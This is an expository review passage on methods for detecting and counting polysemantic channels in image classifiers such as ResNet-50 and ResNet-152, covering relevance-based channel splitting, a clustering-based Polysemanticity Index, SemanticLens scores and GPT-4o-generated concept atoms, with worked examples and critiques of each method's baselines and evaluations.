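Hesse and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used the class labels to find which classes each channel is relevant to. For every training image, they multiplied the channel's activation by the gradient of the class score, much as in PURE, summed the result over all positions in the map, and divided it by the total for all channels in the layer. A channel is relevant to a class if its share exceeds 3% in more than 75% of the images of that class. If all 2,048 channels contributed equally, each would have a share of about 0.05%, so a relevant channel has more than sixty times that share in most images of the class.

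Because of this step, the method covers more than a channel's responses. Barez and colleagues require a polysemantic feature to affect the network's behaviour towards both of its concepts, and a channel that contributes a large share of two class scores comes close to meeting that condition. But the step also makes Hesse and colleagues miss any concept that the channel responds to without contributing much to a class.

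Channel 1660 is relevant to "digital clock" and "cauliflower". A channel can be relevant to two classes because they share a concept, as breeds of dog do, so the next step is to find out whether the same earlier channels drive it in both cases. For each class $t$, Hesse and colleagues average the contribution of every earlier channel $i$ to channel $c$ over the training images $X^{(t)}$:

$$\mathrm{ARV}(c,t)_i = \frac{1}{|X^{(t)}|} \sum_{x \in X^{(t)}} \mathcal{A}_i^{c}(x)$$

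$\mathcal{A}_i^{c}(x)$ is the contribution on image $x$, again activation times gradient. The resulting list of numbers is the average relevance vector (ARV). The cosine similarity of two such vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$S_{\cos}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the earlier channels contribute in the same proportions for both classes, and 0 if no channel contributes to both. Hesse and colleagues call a channel γ-polysemantic for two classes if the similarity is below a threshold γ, which they set at 0.5. For clocks and cauliflowers in channel 1660, it is 0.47.

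A made-up example with three earlier channels gives the same value. Suppose A, B and C contribute 5, 1 and 2 on clock images, and 1, 5 and 2 on cauliflower images. The numerator is 5 × 1 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14. Both vectors have length √30, so the similarity is 14/30, or 0.47. A contributes mainly on clocks, B mainly on cauliflowers, and C equally on both, so a similarity of 0.47 is compatible with a good deal of shared input.

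Channel 1660 is only just below the threshold γ, and would not have counted as polysemantic if γ were 0.45. Hesse and colleagues picked γ by hand, along with the 3% and 75% used for relevance. As a guide, they looked up how close the class names are in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, for every pair of classes that share a relevant channel. Almost all the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.5 had names that were far apart, so the method is unlikely to mistake two breeds of dog for two concepts. The distance between names is weaker evidence that two classes look different, because things with unrelated names can share a shape, like the washing machines and tunnels that Fong and Vedaldi found together in one AlexNet filter.

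### Building the two new channels

PURE assigns images to virtual neurons without changing the network. Hesse and colleagues rebuilt the connections, so that each concept got a real channel that researchers can inspect with the usual tools. They inserted a copy of the layer in front of the original and, in the copy, replaced channel 1660 with three channels. All three start with the incoming connections of channel 1660 and then lose some of them:

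- The first loses the connections from earlier channels that matter mainly for cauliflowers.
- The second loses those from channels that matter mainly for clocks.
- The third, called the residual, keeps only the connections that belong to neither class in particular.

An earlier channel matters mainly for cauliflowers if its average relevance for them, multiplied by a factor ρ between 0 and 1, is still greater than its relevance for clocks. A program searches for the ρ that makes the two new channels respond as differently as possible to the training images of the two classes.

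The original channel then receives the sum of the first two channels minus the residual. The subtraction is necessary because the shared connections are present in both new channels and would otherwise count twice. With ρ at 0.5, the made-up example works out like this on a clock image:

| Channel | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| First (clocks) | 5 | removed | 2 | 7 |
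| Second (cauliflowers) | removed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Residual | removed | removed | 2 | 2 |

Since 7 + 3 − 2 = 8, the original channel has the same activation as before, so nothing later in the network changes, including its predictions.

Hesse and colleagues tested the new channels on ImageNet's validation images, which had not been used to build the channels. On clock images, the first channel behaved much like the original channel 1660 and the second hardly responded. On cauliflower images it was the other way round. They also generated pictures that maximize each channel's activation. The picture for the original channel contains both cauliflower patterns and parts of digital clocks. The pictures for the new channels separate the two more clearly, though faint cauliflower patterns remain in the one for clocks. They suggest that these patterns come from connections the new channels still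 share.

They then repeated the procedure for every channel in the layer that met their definition. They do not report how many of the 2,048 channels that was. Averaged over all of them, the activations of the new channels, as a percentage of the original channel's activation, were:

| Images | Channel for the first class | Channel for the second class | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
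| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Each new channel keeps slightly more than the full activation for its own class and falls slightly below zero for the other. On images of one class, the inputs reserved for the other have a slight net inhibitory effect on the original channel, so deleting their connections raises the activation above 100%. This helps to explain why the real channels separate so much better than those in the made-up example, where every contribution is positive.

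If the three channels reproduced the original exactly, each row of averages would total 100% after subtracting the residual. The rows total 105% and 104%, and Hesse and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also left out images on which the original channel's share of the class score was 3% or less, which could be up to a quarter of the images. They report the averages without any measure of spread, so some channels could have split badly.

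### Separate routes and separate concepts

The experiment shows that clocks and cauliflowers drive channel 1660 largely through different earlier channels, even for images the researchers did not use to make the split. A list of labels or a CLIP embedding cannot establish this, because neither contains information about the connections inside the classifier.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) tested in *DUNE* whether dividing a neuron's connections at random also produces cleaner parts. They used a later method, developed by a team that includes Hesse, and worked mainly with DINOv2, a vision transformer, but they too split neurons by the contributions from the preceding layer. They scored each unit from 0 to 100 by how similar its top images were in the network's own representation. The original neurons averaged 36.2, compared with 35.7 when their weights were divided into random groups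 and 64.9 when they were divided by contribution. The improvement therefore depends on which connections are grouped together.

Separate pathways into a unit don't always carry unrelated concepts, however. Olah and colleagues described dog-head units that merge separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and a method that clusters a unit's inputs could well split these units. The comparison by class would usually miss this case, because images of most breeds include heads facing both ways.

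The method can also make the opposite error, because Hesse and colleagues look back only one layer. If the preceding layer had already mixed two unrelated concepts, the same channels in that layer would drive the later channel for both, the cosine similarity would be high, and the later channel would seem to hold one concept.

### Why a split does not give a total

Hesse and colleagues compare two classes at a time. They argue that a channel with more than two concepts can be broken down into several cases of two, and expect that applying the method repeatedly would handle them, but they did not try it. It is also unclear how to turn the pairwise results into a count of concepts. Suppose a channel matters to three classes, and two earlier channels contribute (1, 0) for the first class, (1, 1) for the second and (0, 1) for the third. The second class has a similarity of 0.71 with each of the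 others, so neither of those pairs meets the definition. The first and third classes have a similarity of 0 and do meet it. The threshold does not determine whether the channel holds two concepts, both contained in the second class, or three concepts that overlap.

Later methods produce a number for each feature. Gupta and Kumar choose the number of clusters automatically, and Norrenbrock and colleagues split all the features of a classifier and use the parts for prediction. Bağcı and colleagues use neither class labels nor a fixed number of clusters. They cluster with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and leaves out doubtful ones. Some DINOv2 neurons stay whole, while others split into as many as eight parts in the examples shown. One neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans splits into three.

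They tried the method on one convolutional network, ConvNeXt V2. The similarity of each unit's top images rose from 9.9 to 32.7, but the score for how well a single concept predicted a unit's activation across all test images rose only from 18.2 to 18.5. The parts therefore looked cleaner than the original channels at their strongest activations, but hardly any cleaner over the full range.

The number of parts still depends on a setting, HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size. A lower minimum gives more clusters. In one run on the last layer of DINOv2, the method split 673 of the 768 neurons, which gave an average of about four parts per neuron across the layer. Other runs on the same layer gave about eight or sixteen. Bağcı and colleagues had chosen these averages beforehand to make the split layer as large as those of the methods they were comparing it with, and adjusted the minimum cluster size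 or the number of image regions to reach them.

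## Clustering the images that excite a channel: the Polysemanticity Index

Bağcı and colleagues could influence the number of parts by changing a setting. Gupta and Kumar wanted a procedure that chooses each channel's number of clusters from the data and estimates how far the result exceeds chance. Their Polysemanticity Index uses only the images that excite a channel, not its incoming connections. It gives each channel a score between 0 and 1 and a number of clusters between two and five.

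### From a channel to 50 points

Gupta and Kumar enlarged the images in Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, to 224 by 224 pixels and ran them through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each channel in layer3 and layer4, they found the 50 highest activations across all positions in all images. Around each of these positions they cropped a patch the size of the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence the activation at a single position. They then used CLIP to turn each patch into a vector of 512 numbers, which they scaled to length one.

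This step has two weaknesses that affect every later step. First, ResNet-50's filter sizes and strides give layer4 a receptive field more than 400 pixels wide, which is larger than the photograph. Each patch therefore contains nearly the whole picture, and its embedding reflects the background as well as whatever excited the channel. Second, the procedure as described allows several of the 50 patches to come from neighbouring positions in one photograph. These near-duplicates would form a tight cluster whatever the channel detects.

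### Three scores and a product

The first score measures how well the patches separate into groups. K-means divides the 50 embeddings into two, three, four and then five clusters, and the index keeps the number with the highest average silhouette, $\bar{s}_k$:

$$S = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{k \in \{2,\dots,5\}} \bar{s}_k\Big)$$

The second score measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images. It uses normalised mutual information:

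$$Q = \frac{2\, I(y; l)}{H(y) + H(l)}$$

Here $y$ is the list of class labels and $l$ is the list of cluster assignments. $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a list, and $I(y;l)$ is how much knowing a patch's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. $Q$ is 1 if clusters and classes coincide and 0 if they are unrelated.

The third score measures how clearly words describe each cluster. Gupta and Kumar combined 200 class names and 67 generic concepts with six sentence templates to make 1,602 prompts. CLIP can compare images with text, so they averaged the embeddings in each cluster $j$ and found the two prompts most similar to the average. If these similarities are $s_j^{(1)}$ and $s_j^{(2)}$, the score for $k$ clusters is the average gap between them:

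$$D = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(s_j^{(1)} - s_j^{(2)}\big)$$

All three scores can be above zero by luck. Gupta and Kumar therefore computed each one again on 20 randomised versions of the data, which gave a chance average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. They counted how many standard deviations the real score lies above the average, and squeezed the result into the range from 0 to 1:

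$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{S - \mu}{\sigma}$$

They treated $Q$ and $D$ the same way. A score equal to the chance average becomes 0.5. The index is the product $\hat{S} \cdot \hat{Q} \cdot \hat{D}$, so a channel has to score well on all three to get a high value.

Take a made-up channel whose patches show 25 cars and 25 cats, all the cars from one class and all the cats from another. Suppose the average silhouette is 0.30 with two clusters and lower with three, four or five, so the index keeps two. One cluster contains 23 cars and 2 cats, and the other 2 cars and 23 cats. The class labels and the cluster labels each have an entropy of one bit, and knowing the cluster removes 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the class, so $Q$ is 2 × 0.60 / (1 + 1), or 0.60. If the gap between the best two prompts is 0.03 for the cars and 0.01 for the cats, $D$ is 0.02. With some plausible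 chance values, the calculation goes on like this:

| Score | Raw value | Chance average | Standard deviation | z | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Match with classes | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 29 | 1.00 |
| Distinctness in words | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.73 |

The index for this channel is 0.88 × 1.00 × 0.73, or 0.64. A channel at chance on all three scores would get 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125.

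### What the second and third scores measure

Gupta and Kumar intended $D$ to show whether the clusters differ in meaning, but it only measures how clearly each cluster matches one prompt over the others, without comparing the clusters themselves. Two clusters that both match "dog" best could each have a large gap and give the channel a high score. A cluster of dog faces could also have a small gap merely because the list contains several breeds of dog, or because two templates for the same breed fit almost equally well.

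$Q$ has a different problem, because it depends on how a channel's concepts are spread over the classes. A channel that responds to two similar dog breeds can score close to 1 if the clusters follow the breeds, even if both breeds excite it through the same shared trait. Suppose instead that a channel responds to columns and foliage, and each of its 50 patches comes from a different class. Every shuffling of the cluster labels then gives the same mutual information as the real labels, so $\hat{Q}$ is 0.5 however different columns and foliage look.

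### Most high-scoring channels split into two or three

Gupta and Kumar looked at the number of clusters chosen for the high-scoring channels in layer4. The vast majority had two or three, and very few had four or five. They took this as support for the assumption that a polysemantic channel usually encodes only a few separate concepts.

Two layer4 channels illustrate the index. The patches for channel 1680, which scored high, split about 54 to 46 between a cluster of vertical, column-like structures and a cluster of foliage and textured backgrounds. Channel 1721 consistently responds to dog faces. Its patches form small subgroups by pose and viewpoint, but its low distinctness score lowers the product. Because channel 1680's second cluster includes backgrounds, the clusters may partly reflect the surroundings in the photographs.

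The finding of two or three clusters applies only to channels that had already scored high, and Gupta and Kumar don't state a cut-off for "high", so it can't be turned into an average for the layer. The silhouette score can also produce too few clusters when some of a channel's concepts are much closer together than others, as with the cat faces, fox faces and car fronts.

The search also starts at two clusters, so the index can't return a count of one. If no division has a positive average silhouette, $S$ is zero, but this will rarely happen, since even points spaced at regular intervals score above zero. Channel 1721 gets a lower score for its dog faces, but the index still counts at least two clusters.

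Counting two concepts in channels that hold only one inflates the average number of concepts per channel. Suppose 70 of 100 channels hold one concept and 30 hold three, so the true average is 1.6. A method that counts correctly for the 30 but finds two concepts in each of the other 70 would give an average of 2.3.

### Better than chance, but which chance?

Gupta and Kumar tested the index by comparing the scores of real channels with scores from randomised data. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a randomly chosen result from the randomised data. A value of 0.5 means the index separates the two no better than chance, and 1 means every real channel scores higher than every randomised result.

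| Score | layer4 | layer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| Separation only | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Match with classes only | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| Distinctness in words only | 0.874 | 0.820 |

The paper's main text gives 0.599 for the full index in layer4, but this appears to be an error, because the table and the introduction agree on a different value.

An AUROC of 0.987 means that almost every channel in layer4 scores above a typical chance result. Nearly all of them could be polysemantic, but it is more likely that a channel can score above chance without being polysemantic, because the top images of any selective channel have some structure, such as the poses in channel 1721.

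The baseline for separation has a more basic fault. To create data without clusters, Gupta and Kumar describe multiplying all 50 embeddings by the same random rotation matrix $R$. Rotating a map doesn't change the distances between the towns on it, and rotating embeddings doesn't change their similarities either:

$$(R z_i) \cdot (R z_j) = z_i^{\top} R^{\top} R\, z_j = z_i \cdot z_j$$

The silhouette depends only on these distances, so rotation doesn't change it, apart from small differences when k-means starts from different random centres. The chance average then equals the real score, so $z$ is about 0 and $\hat{S}$ is about 0.5 for every channel. The made-up channel would get an index of 0.37 instead of 0.64.

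The results don't fit this description. If $\hat{S}$ were about 0.5 for every channel, its AUROC would also be about 0.5, but the table gives 1.000. The paper's method section says that rotations preserve distances, while its results section attributes the 1.000 to rotations destroying the geometric structure. The program may have rotated each embedding separately, which would scatter the points in random directions. In 512 dimensions, such points are nearly perpendicular to one another and form hardly any clusters. Almost any 50 photographs would look clustered by comparison, so a perfect AUROC against this baseline would mean very little.

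A better baseline would draw 50 artificial points from a single cloud with the same centre and the same spread in each direction as the real embeddings, then cluster them the same way. The spread matters because a long, thin cloud has a fairly high silhouette when k-means cuts it across the middle. A channel for dog faces that vary gradually from left-facing to right-facing would then score about the same as the artificial points, and a channel with a real gap between two groups would score higher. Fifty points are too few to estimate the spread in 512 dimensions, so a researcher would first have to reduce the embeddings to a few dimensions. With this baseline, a channel could also get a count of one if its best clustering scored no higher than that of the artificial points.

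Gupta and Kumar suggest two baselines for distinctness. One compares the clusters with text from an unrelated domain, which changes the score. The other shuffles the assignment of text embeddings. If this means attaching the names to different embeddings, it has the same fault as the rotation, because changing the names doesn't change the two highest similarities. The baseline for the match with classes shuffles the cluster labels, and it is sound except in cases like the one with columns and foliage.

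### Swapping patches

Clusters in CLIP's embedding space may not matter to the ResNet. Gupta and Kumar tested this on ten high-scoring channels in layer4 by replacing the patch that excited the channel most in an image and measuring the change in activation at that position:

| Change to the image | Effect on the activation |
|---|---|
| Insert a patch from the same cluster | Rises by 0.15 on average |
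| Insert a patch from the channel's other cluster | Falls |
| Insert a patch from an unrelated channel | Falls |
| Insert a patch from the same cluster somewhere else in the image | Hardly changes |

The 0.15 is relative to the channel's typical activation range. A further control altered a different region of the image, and the activation did not rise in the same way. The differences between the first condition and the controls were statistically significant.

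So the clusters correspond to something that affects the channel. But the fall after inserting a patch from the other cluster is odd. If the channel responds to cars OR cats, a cat patch from among its 50 strongest should excite it about as much as a car patch does. One explanation is that the response also depends on the surroundings, so a cat's face pasted into a street scene no longer excites the channel. In that case the channel doesn't behave like a simple OR of two patches, and the clusters may partly reflect differences between scenes.

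The test with a patch placed elsewhere is weak support for Gupta and Kumar's conclusion that the channel is sensitive to the pattern's exact location. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so a patch pasted into another part of the image should mainly raise the activation there, and they measured the activation at the original position. They also didn't run the swaps on low-scoring channels. If the pose subgroups of channel 1721 passed the same test, the swaps would confirm that the clusters are real, but not that they are separate concepts.

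### Rankings that change with the sample

Gupta and Kumar's rankings of channels seem sensitive to the number of patches used, although they call the rankings robust to reasonable changes in the settings. They ranked the channels again using fewer patches and measured the rank correlation with the 50-patch ranking, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was about 0.21 with 10 patches and 0.42 with 40. The 40 strongest patches are all among the 50 strongest, so adding ten weaker patches was enough to reorder the channels considerably.

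Some of this instability may come from the calibration. A standard deviation estimated from 20 random samples is typically off by about 16%, and this error affects every $z$. The squeezing step also makes large values of $z$ almost indistinguishable, since 5 becomes 0.993 and 10 becomes 0.99995. If many channels are far above chance on separation and class match, their order depends mostly on distinctness, the least stable of the three scores. When Gupta and Kumar replaced CLIP's text encoder with another version, the old and new distinctness scores of 200 channels had a rank correlation of only about 0.21.

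They acknowledge another limitation, which is that the strongest patches may miss concepts that excite a channel moderately. Over 10,000 images, a layer4 channel has 490,000 activations, one for each position in each 7 × 7 map. The 50 strongest are about 0.01% of these, whereas Network Dissection's threshold keeps 0.5%, about fifty times as many. If a channel responds strongly to clocks and half as strongly to cauliflowers, all 50 patches may show clocks. The index would then divide the clocks into at least two clusters and miss the cauliflowers.

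*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) addresses this problem for language models by sampling 1,000 text excerpts evenly across the top 1% of a feature's activations, so the sample isn't limited to the strongest activations. The method then divides the excerpts into five clusters for every feature, which fixes the number of clusters in advance.

### Clarity and Polysemanticity: two clusters for every neuron

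*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the images that excite a neuron most, but doesn't count the neuron's concepts. Its scores resemble the CLIP distances used to evaluate PURE, an earlier method from a paper Dreyer also led. The team first crops each image to the part that contributed to the neuron's activation, which removes much of the background that a full receptive field would include. A second network, DINOv2 by default, then embeds the crops.

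Their Clarity score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ embeddings:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

It is high when the images have an obvious common theme. For the Polysemanticity score, a clustering algorithm divides the embeddings into two groups, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and the score measures how far apart their average directions are:

$$\text{Polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_{v \in V_1} v,\ \sum_{v \in V_2} v\Big)$$

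Suppose that 15 of a neuron's 30 crops show cats and 15 show cars. All the cats have the same embedding, all the cars have another, and the two embeddings are perpendicular. The cosine between the two clusters is 0, so Polysemanticity is 1. If there are instead 10 cats, 10 cars and 10 clocks, all perpendicular to one another, the algorithm has to put two of the three kinds together, say the cars and clocks. Their sum is still perpendicular to the cats, so Polysemanticity is again 1, although the neuron now encodes three concepts. Clarity falls from 0.48 to 0.31, but it would also fall if the neuron encoded only two concepts and the crops showing each were less alike.

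Dreyer and colleagues report an average Polysemanticity of about 90% for a ResNet-50 trained on a subset of ImageNet. This means that the two halves of a typical neuron's images point in nearly perpendicular directions in DINOv2's space, not that 90% of the neurons are polysemantic. Bağcı and colleagues computed the same score with CLIP for neurons of DINOv2 itself and got an average of 23%. The neurons come from different networks, but part of the gap may well come from the choice of embedding model, because even unrelated photographs tend to have fairly similar CLIP embeddings.

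A low Polysemanticity score doesn't guarantee a coherent neuron either. Bağcı and colleagues applied both scores to the original neurons, to the parts produced by their own method and to the units produced by several others. One of these was Semi-NMF, which describes a layer's activations as combinations of a set of learned directions:

| Units | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 59.9 | 23.5 |
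| Semi-NMF | 55.9 | 21.7 |
| Parts split by Bağcı and colleagues | 68.0 | 15.1 |

Semi-NMF's units have lower Polysemanticity than the original neurons, but their top images are also less alike. The score is probably lower because, when a unit's images have little in common, the averages of the two halves are similar. Polysemanticity should therefore be read together with the score for how alike the images are.

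### What people saw

Unlike Gupta and Kumar, Dreyer and colleagues checked their scores against human judgement. They showed paid online participants the 20 strongest image crops for a neuron and asked how many distinct themes they saw: one, two, three or more, or no common theme. The neurons came from the penultimate layers of three ResNets. Each task also included a control question with a known answer, using crops from either one clear neuron or a mixture of two. After removing participants who did badly on the controls, they had 85 sets of responses.

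The computed scores correlated well with people's answers, with coefficients above 0.74. Polysemanticity matched the answers better than either Clarity or the gain in Clarity from splitting the images into two clusters.

The analysis coded human answers of "one" as 0, "two" and "three or more" both as 1, and "no common theme" as 0.5. Because this merged the two higher counts, the correlations support the score as a way to tell one theme from several, but they don't test whether the automatic counts match human counts.

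The control questions would be a good test for a counting method. A researcher could mix 25 patches from each of two clear channels, or 17, 17 and 16 from three, and see whether the method recovers the number of channels. Sets of 50 patches from a single clear channel would show how often the method splits one concept into several.

### Choosing the number for each neuron

In *SPICE* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Lee, Kwon and colleagues object to methods that preset the number of clusters. Their method determines the number automatically for each neuron. It also avoids rules for tracing activity back that are specific to one kind of network, so they can apply it to both convolutional networks and transformers and compare how polysemanticity varies with depth and architecture.

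The Polysemanticity Index selects the number of clusters automatically, but the minimum is two. HDBSCAN, which Bağcı and colleagues use, can return a single cluster. When it finds only one in the contributions to a neuron, as it did for neuron 37 of DINOv2, they don't split the neuron.

In *DPMI*, a later paper on the same conference's website, Gupta and Kumar replaced k-means and the silhouette with a Dirichlet process mixture model. This model treats the data as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds and infers their number and positions, so a researcher doesn't have to set the number beforehand. The new index combines the number of clouds with a measure of how little they overlap.

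Gupta and Kumar tested the index on a toy benchmark whose setup they controlled. Its rank correlation with the true values was 0.755, higher than that of seven other measures. In a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, where Fourier analysis gives an independent measure of what each neuron does, the correlation was only 0.255. They call the part of the model that infers the number of clouds essential, but removing it lowered the correlation by only 0.040 to 0.045.

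## Describing a channel in words: thirteen concepts per channel in ResNet-152

Clustering sorts a channel's images into groups but doesn't name them. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and responds in text, can describe them. In *CoE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe patches for 3,840 channels of a ResNet-152, and counted the different words it produced. They report an average of 13 "concept atoms" per channel, far more than the two or three clusters that Gupta and Kumar found in most of their high-scoring ResNet-50 channels.

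### From 15 patches to a list of words

ResNet-152 has the same four stages as ResNet-50 but more blocks in them. Yu and colleagues studied the channels at the end of each stage. For every channel they selected 15 image patches with Concept Relevance Propagation, a method that ranks images by how much the channel contributed to the network's output. GPT-4o then received all 15 patches together, with the relevant regions highlighted, and instructions to work in three steps:

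1. List the objects and attributes that appear in at least five of the patches.
2. Describe each patch using the items on this list that it contains.
3. If that yields fewer than three words for a patch, add words specific to that patch.

Each patch therefore gets three words, which makes 45 words per channel. The instructions suggest 13 kinds of content: object category, scene, object part, colour, texture, material, position, transparency, brightness, shape, size, edges and relationships. (It is a coincidence that the average number of atoms is also 13.)

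Yu and colleagues next merged words that mean the same thing, such as "barrier" and "fence", using DeBERTa, a language model that classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They write that they drop one of two words if DeBERTa labels the pair "entailment" or "neutral". Taken literally, this rule would merge "shark" with "blue", since neither word implies or excludes the other, but their published examples keep such words separate. The words that remain are the concept atoms.

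The supplementary material to *CoE* gives an average of 19.5 words per channel before merging and 16.0 after, with each stage weighted equally. In the last stage alone, the average after merging is 12.7. The main paper gives a figure of 13 for the whole ResNet-152, but this seems to describe only the last stage.

### A score for how evenly the words are spread

Yu and colleagues also give each channel a score, the Concept Polysemanticity Entropy (CPE). Let $P$ be the number of atoms after merging, and $n_i$ the number of times atom $i$ occurs among the 45 words. If $P$ is below 15, they add dummy atoms, each with a count of one, to bring the total to 15. The number of dummy atoms is $\text{Pad} = \max(0,\, 15 - P)$, and the score is

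$$p_i = \frac{n_i}{45 + \text{Pad}}, \qquad \text{CPE} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{P+\text{Pad}} p_i \log p_i}{\log (P + \text{Pad})}$$

The numerator is the entropy of the words, which is high when many atoms occur about equally often. The denominator is the highest entropy possible with that number of atoms, so the score cannot exceed 1. A higher score is supposed to mean a more polysemantic channel.

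Channel 141 in the last stage shows why the formula needs dummy atoms. GPT-4o described all 15 of its patches as "lobster, red, claws". The three atoms occur equally often, so without padding the channel would score 1, the maximum, although it responds to nothing but lobsters. With padding, the calculation is:

| Atoms | Count | Share of the total | Contribution to the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
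| lobster, red, claws | 15 each | 0.263 each | 1.05 |
| 12 dummy atoms | 1 each | 0.018 each | 0.85 |
| All 15 atoms | 57 | 1 | 1.91 |

Dividing 1.91 by log 15, which is 2.71, gives a score of 0.70. Nearly half of the entropy comes from the dummy atoms.

The padding also keeps every channel's score well above zero. If all 45 words merged into a single atom, the formula would add 14 dummy atoms and the score would still be 0.43. Yu and colleagues report scores from about 0.5 to 1 in ResNet-152 and say most channels show a noticeable level of polysemanticity. But a channel for lobsters scores 0.70, so a score in the upper half of the scale is weak evidence of several meanings.

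Because the formula divides by the highest possible entropy, CPE depends more on how evenly the words are spread than on how many there are. For channel 163, which responds to elephants and to barriers such as turnstiles, merging reduced the number of atoms from 28 to 10, but CPE fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

### Sharks, blue and water

The patches for channel 75 in the last stage mostly show sharks in blue water. GPT-4o used "blue" for 12 of the 15 patches, "shark" for nine and "water" for eight. The other patches include two keypads, a burger and a blue monkey's face, and they account for most of the remaining words. After merging, the channel has 14 atoms and a CPE of 0.81.

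Yu and colleagues describe the atoms as non-overlapping in meaning. The words "shark", "blue" and "water" do have different meanings, but in eight of the patches they describe one scene, and responding to one scene doesn't make a channel polysemantic. The instructions make splitting a scene into several concepts almost unavoidable, because they suggest colours, scenes and parts as well as objects and require three words for every patch.

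The words published for five channels in the last stage allow a simple check. The third column below counts only the atoms that occur in at least five patches, the cut-off that GPT-4o was told to use for common content:

| Channel and main content | Atoms after merging | Atoms in at least five patches | CPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141: lobsters | 3 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 366: muzzles, many of them on dogs | 8 | 3 | 0.77 |
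| 75: sharks in blue water | 14 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 1681: masks and faces | 16 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 121: bell peppers and deer | 23 | 3 | 0.88 |

The number of atoms rises from 3 to 23, while the number of common ones stays at two or three. Most of the atoms in the last three channels are words that GPT-4o added for one or two patches. In channel 366, every patch shows a muzzle, and the eight atoms include "plastic", "metal", "leather", "brown" and "yellow", which describe the material or colour of each muzzle.

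Counting only the common atoms wouldn't give the number of concepts either. Channel 121 is the clearest case of polysemanticity in the table, with nine patches of peppers and four of deer. Its three common atoms are "pepper", "green" and "bell", which all describe peppers. The deer appear in too few patches for an atom describing them to count as common.

The number of atoms can be far from the number of concepts. Suppose eight of a channel's patches show digital clocks, all described as "clock, digits, red", and seven show cauliflowers, all described as "cauliflower, white, florets". The channel has two unrelated concepts and six atoms, fewer than the muzzle channel's eight. Its CPE is 0.85, the same as for the channel of masks and faces.

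In this ideal case, dividing the number of atoms by three gives the right number of concepts. Dividing the average of 13 atoms by three would give about four. Even four is probably too high for many channels, because GPT-4o rarely repeats the same three words so consistently, and every variation adds atoms. But two unrelated objects of the same colour share an atom, which lowers the count, so there is no fixed rate for converting atoms into concepts.

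### What the long lists are for

Yu and colleagues made these lists mainly to explain individual predictions. For a given photograph, a language model picks the atom from each important channel's list that best fits the photograph's caption, then writes an explanation from the chosen atoms. Human raters gave these explanations an average of 5.04 out of 6, compared with 3.34 when the system skipped this selection. GPT-4o's ratings were similar, at 5.06 and 3.25.

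A long list helps because it is more likely to contain a suitable word, but it can also make a channel seem to fit almost any picture. In the published explanations, channel 985 in the third stage stands for "fish" when the photograph shows a tench, "texture" for a stone wall, "display" for a space shuttle in a museum-like setting and "grid" for piglets behind a wire fence. The channel may respond to all of these. But the language model receives the caption before selecting a word, so a good rating for the explanation doesn't show that the chosen concept activated the channel.

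### Agreement with people on 300 pairs

To test CPE, Yu and colleagues asked people which of two channels was more polysemantic. They sampled 300 pairs from a library of 7,680 sets of patches, half of them from their own method and half from an earlier dataset with human descriptions. They split the pairs into ten groups, and three participants judged each group. The majority judgment matched the CPE ordering in 75% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

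This is some evidence that CPE can rank channels, but the participants had much the same instructions as GPT-4o. They were asked to compare the number of "common concepts" in the two sets, with the same 13 kinds of content as a guide and the same minimum of five images. Someone who followed these instructions closely would count "shark", "blue" and "water" as three concepts. The test therefore compares people's and GPT-4o's answers to nearly the same question, which isn't how many unrelated things a channel responds to. Because the participants only compared pairs, the result also can't show whether 13 concepts is a reasonable count for any channel.

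### CPE on models built from concepts

CPE has since faced a stricter test. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, applied CPE to concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first compute a score for each of a set of concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone. They chose five models that discover their concepts without labels:

| Model | Image network | How it finds concepts |
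|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Sparse autoencoder |
| MSAE | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Matryoshka sparse autoencoder |
| CFM | DINO-CLIP ViT-B/16 | Matryoshka sparse autoencoder |
| D-CBM | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Clusters of image segments |
| SALF-CBM | ResNet-50 | Training guided by CLIP |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a limited number of directions from a set of thousands. Researchers train it in the hope that each direction will represent one concept. A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder arranges the directions in nested groups, from general to specific. The units studied here therefore come from methods designed to find separate concepts. Four of the five models use vision transformers. The fifth, SALF-CBM, is built on a ResNet, but its units are 4,741 learned concepts rather than the ResNet's own channels.

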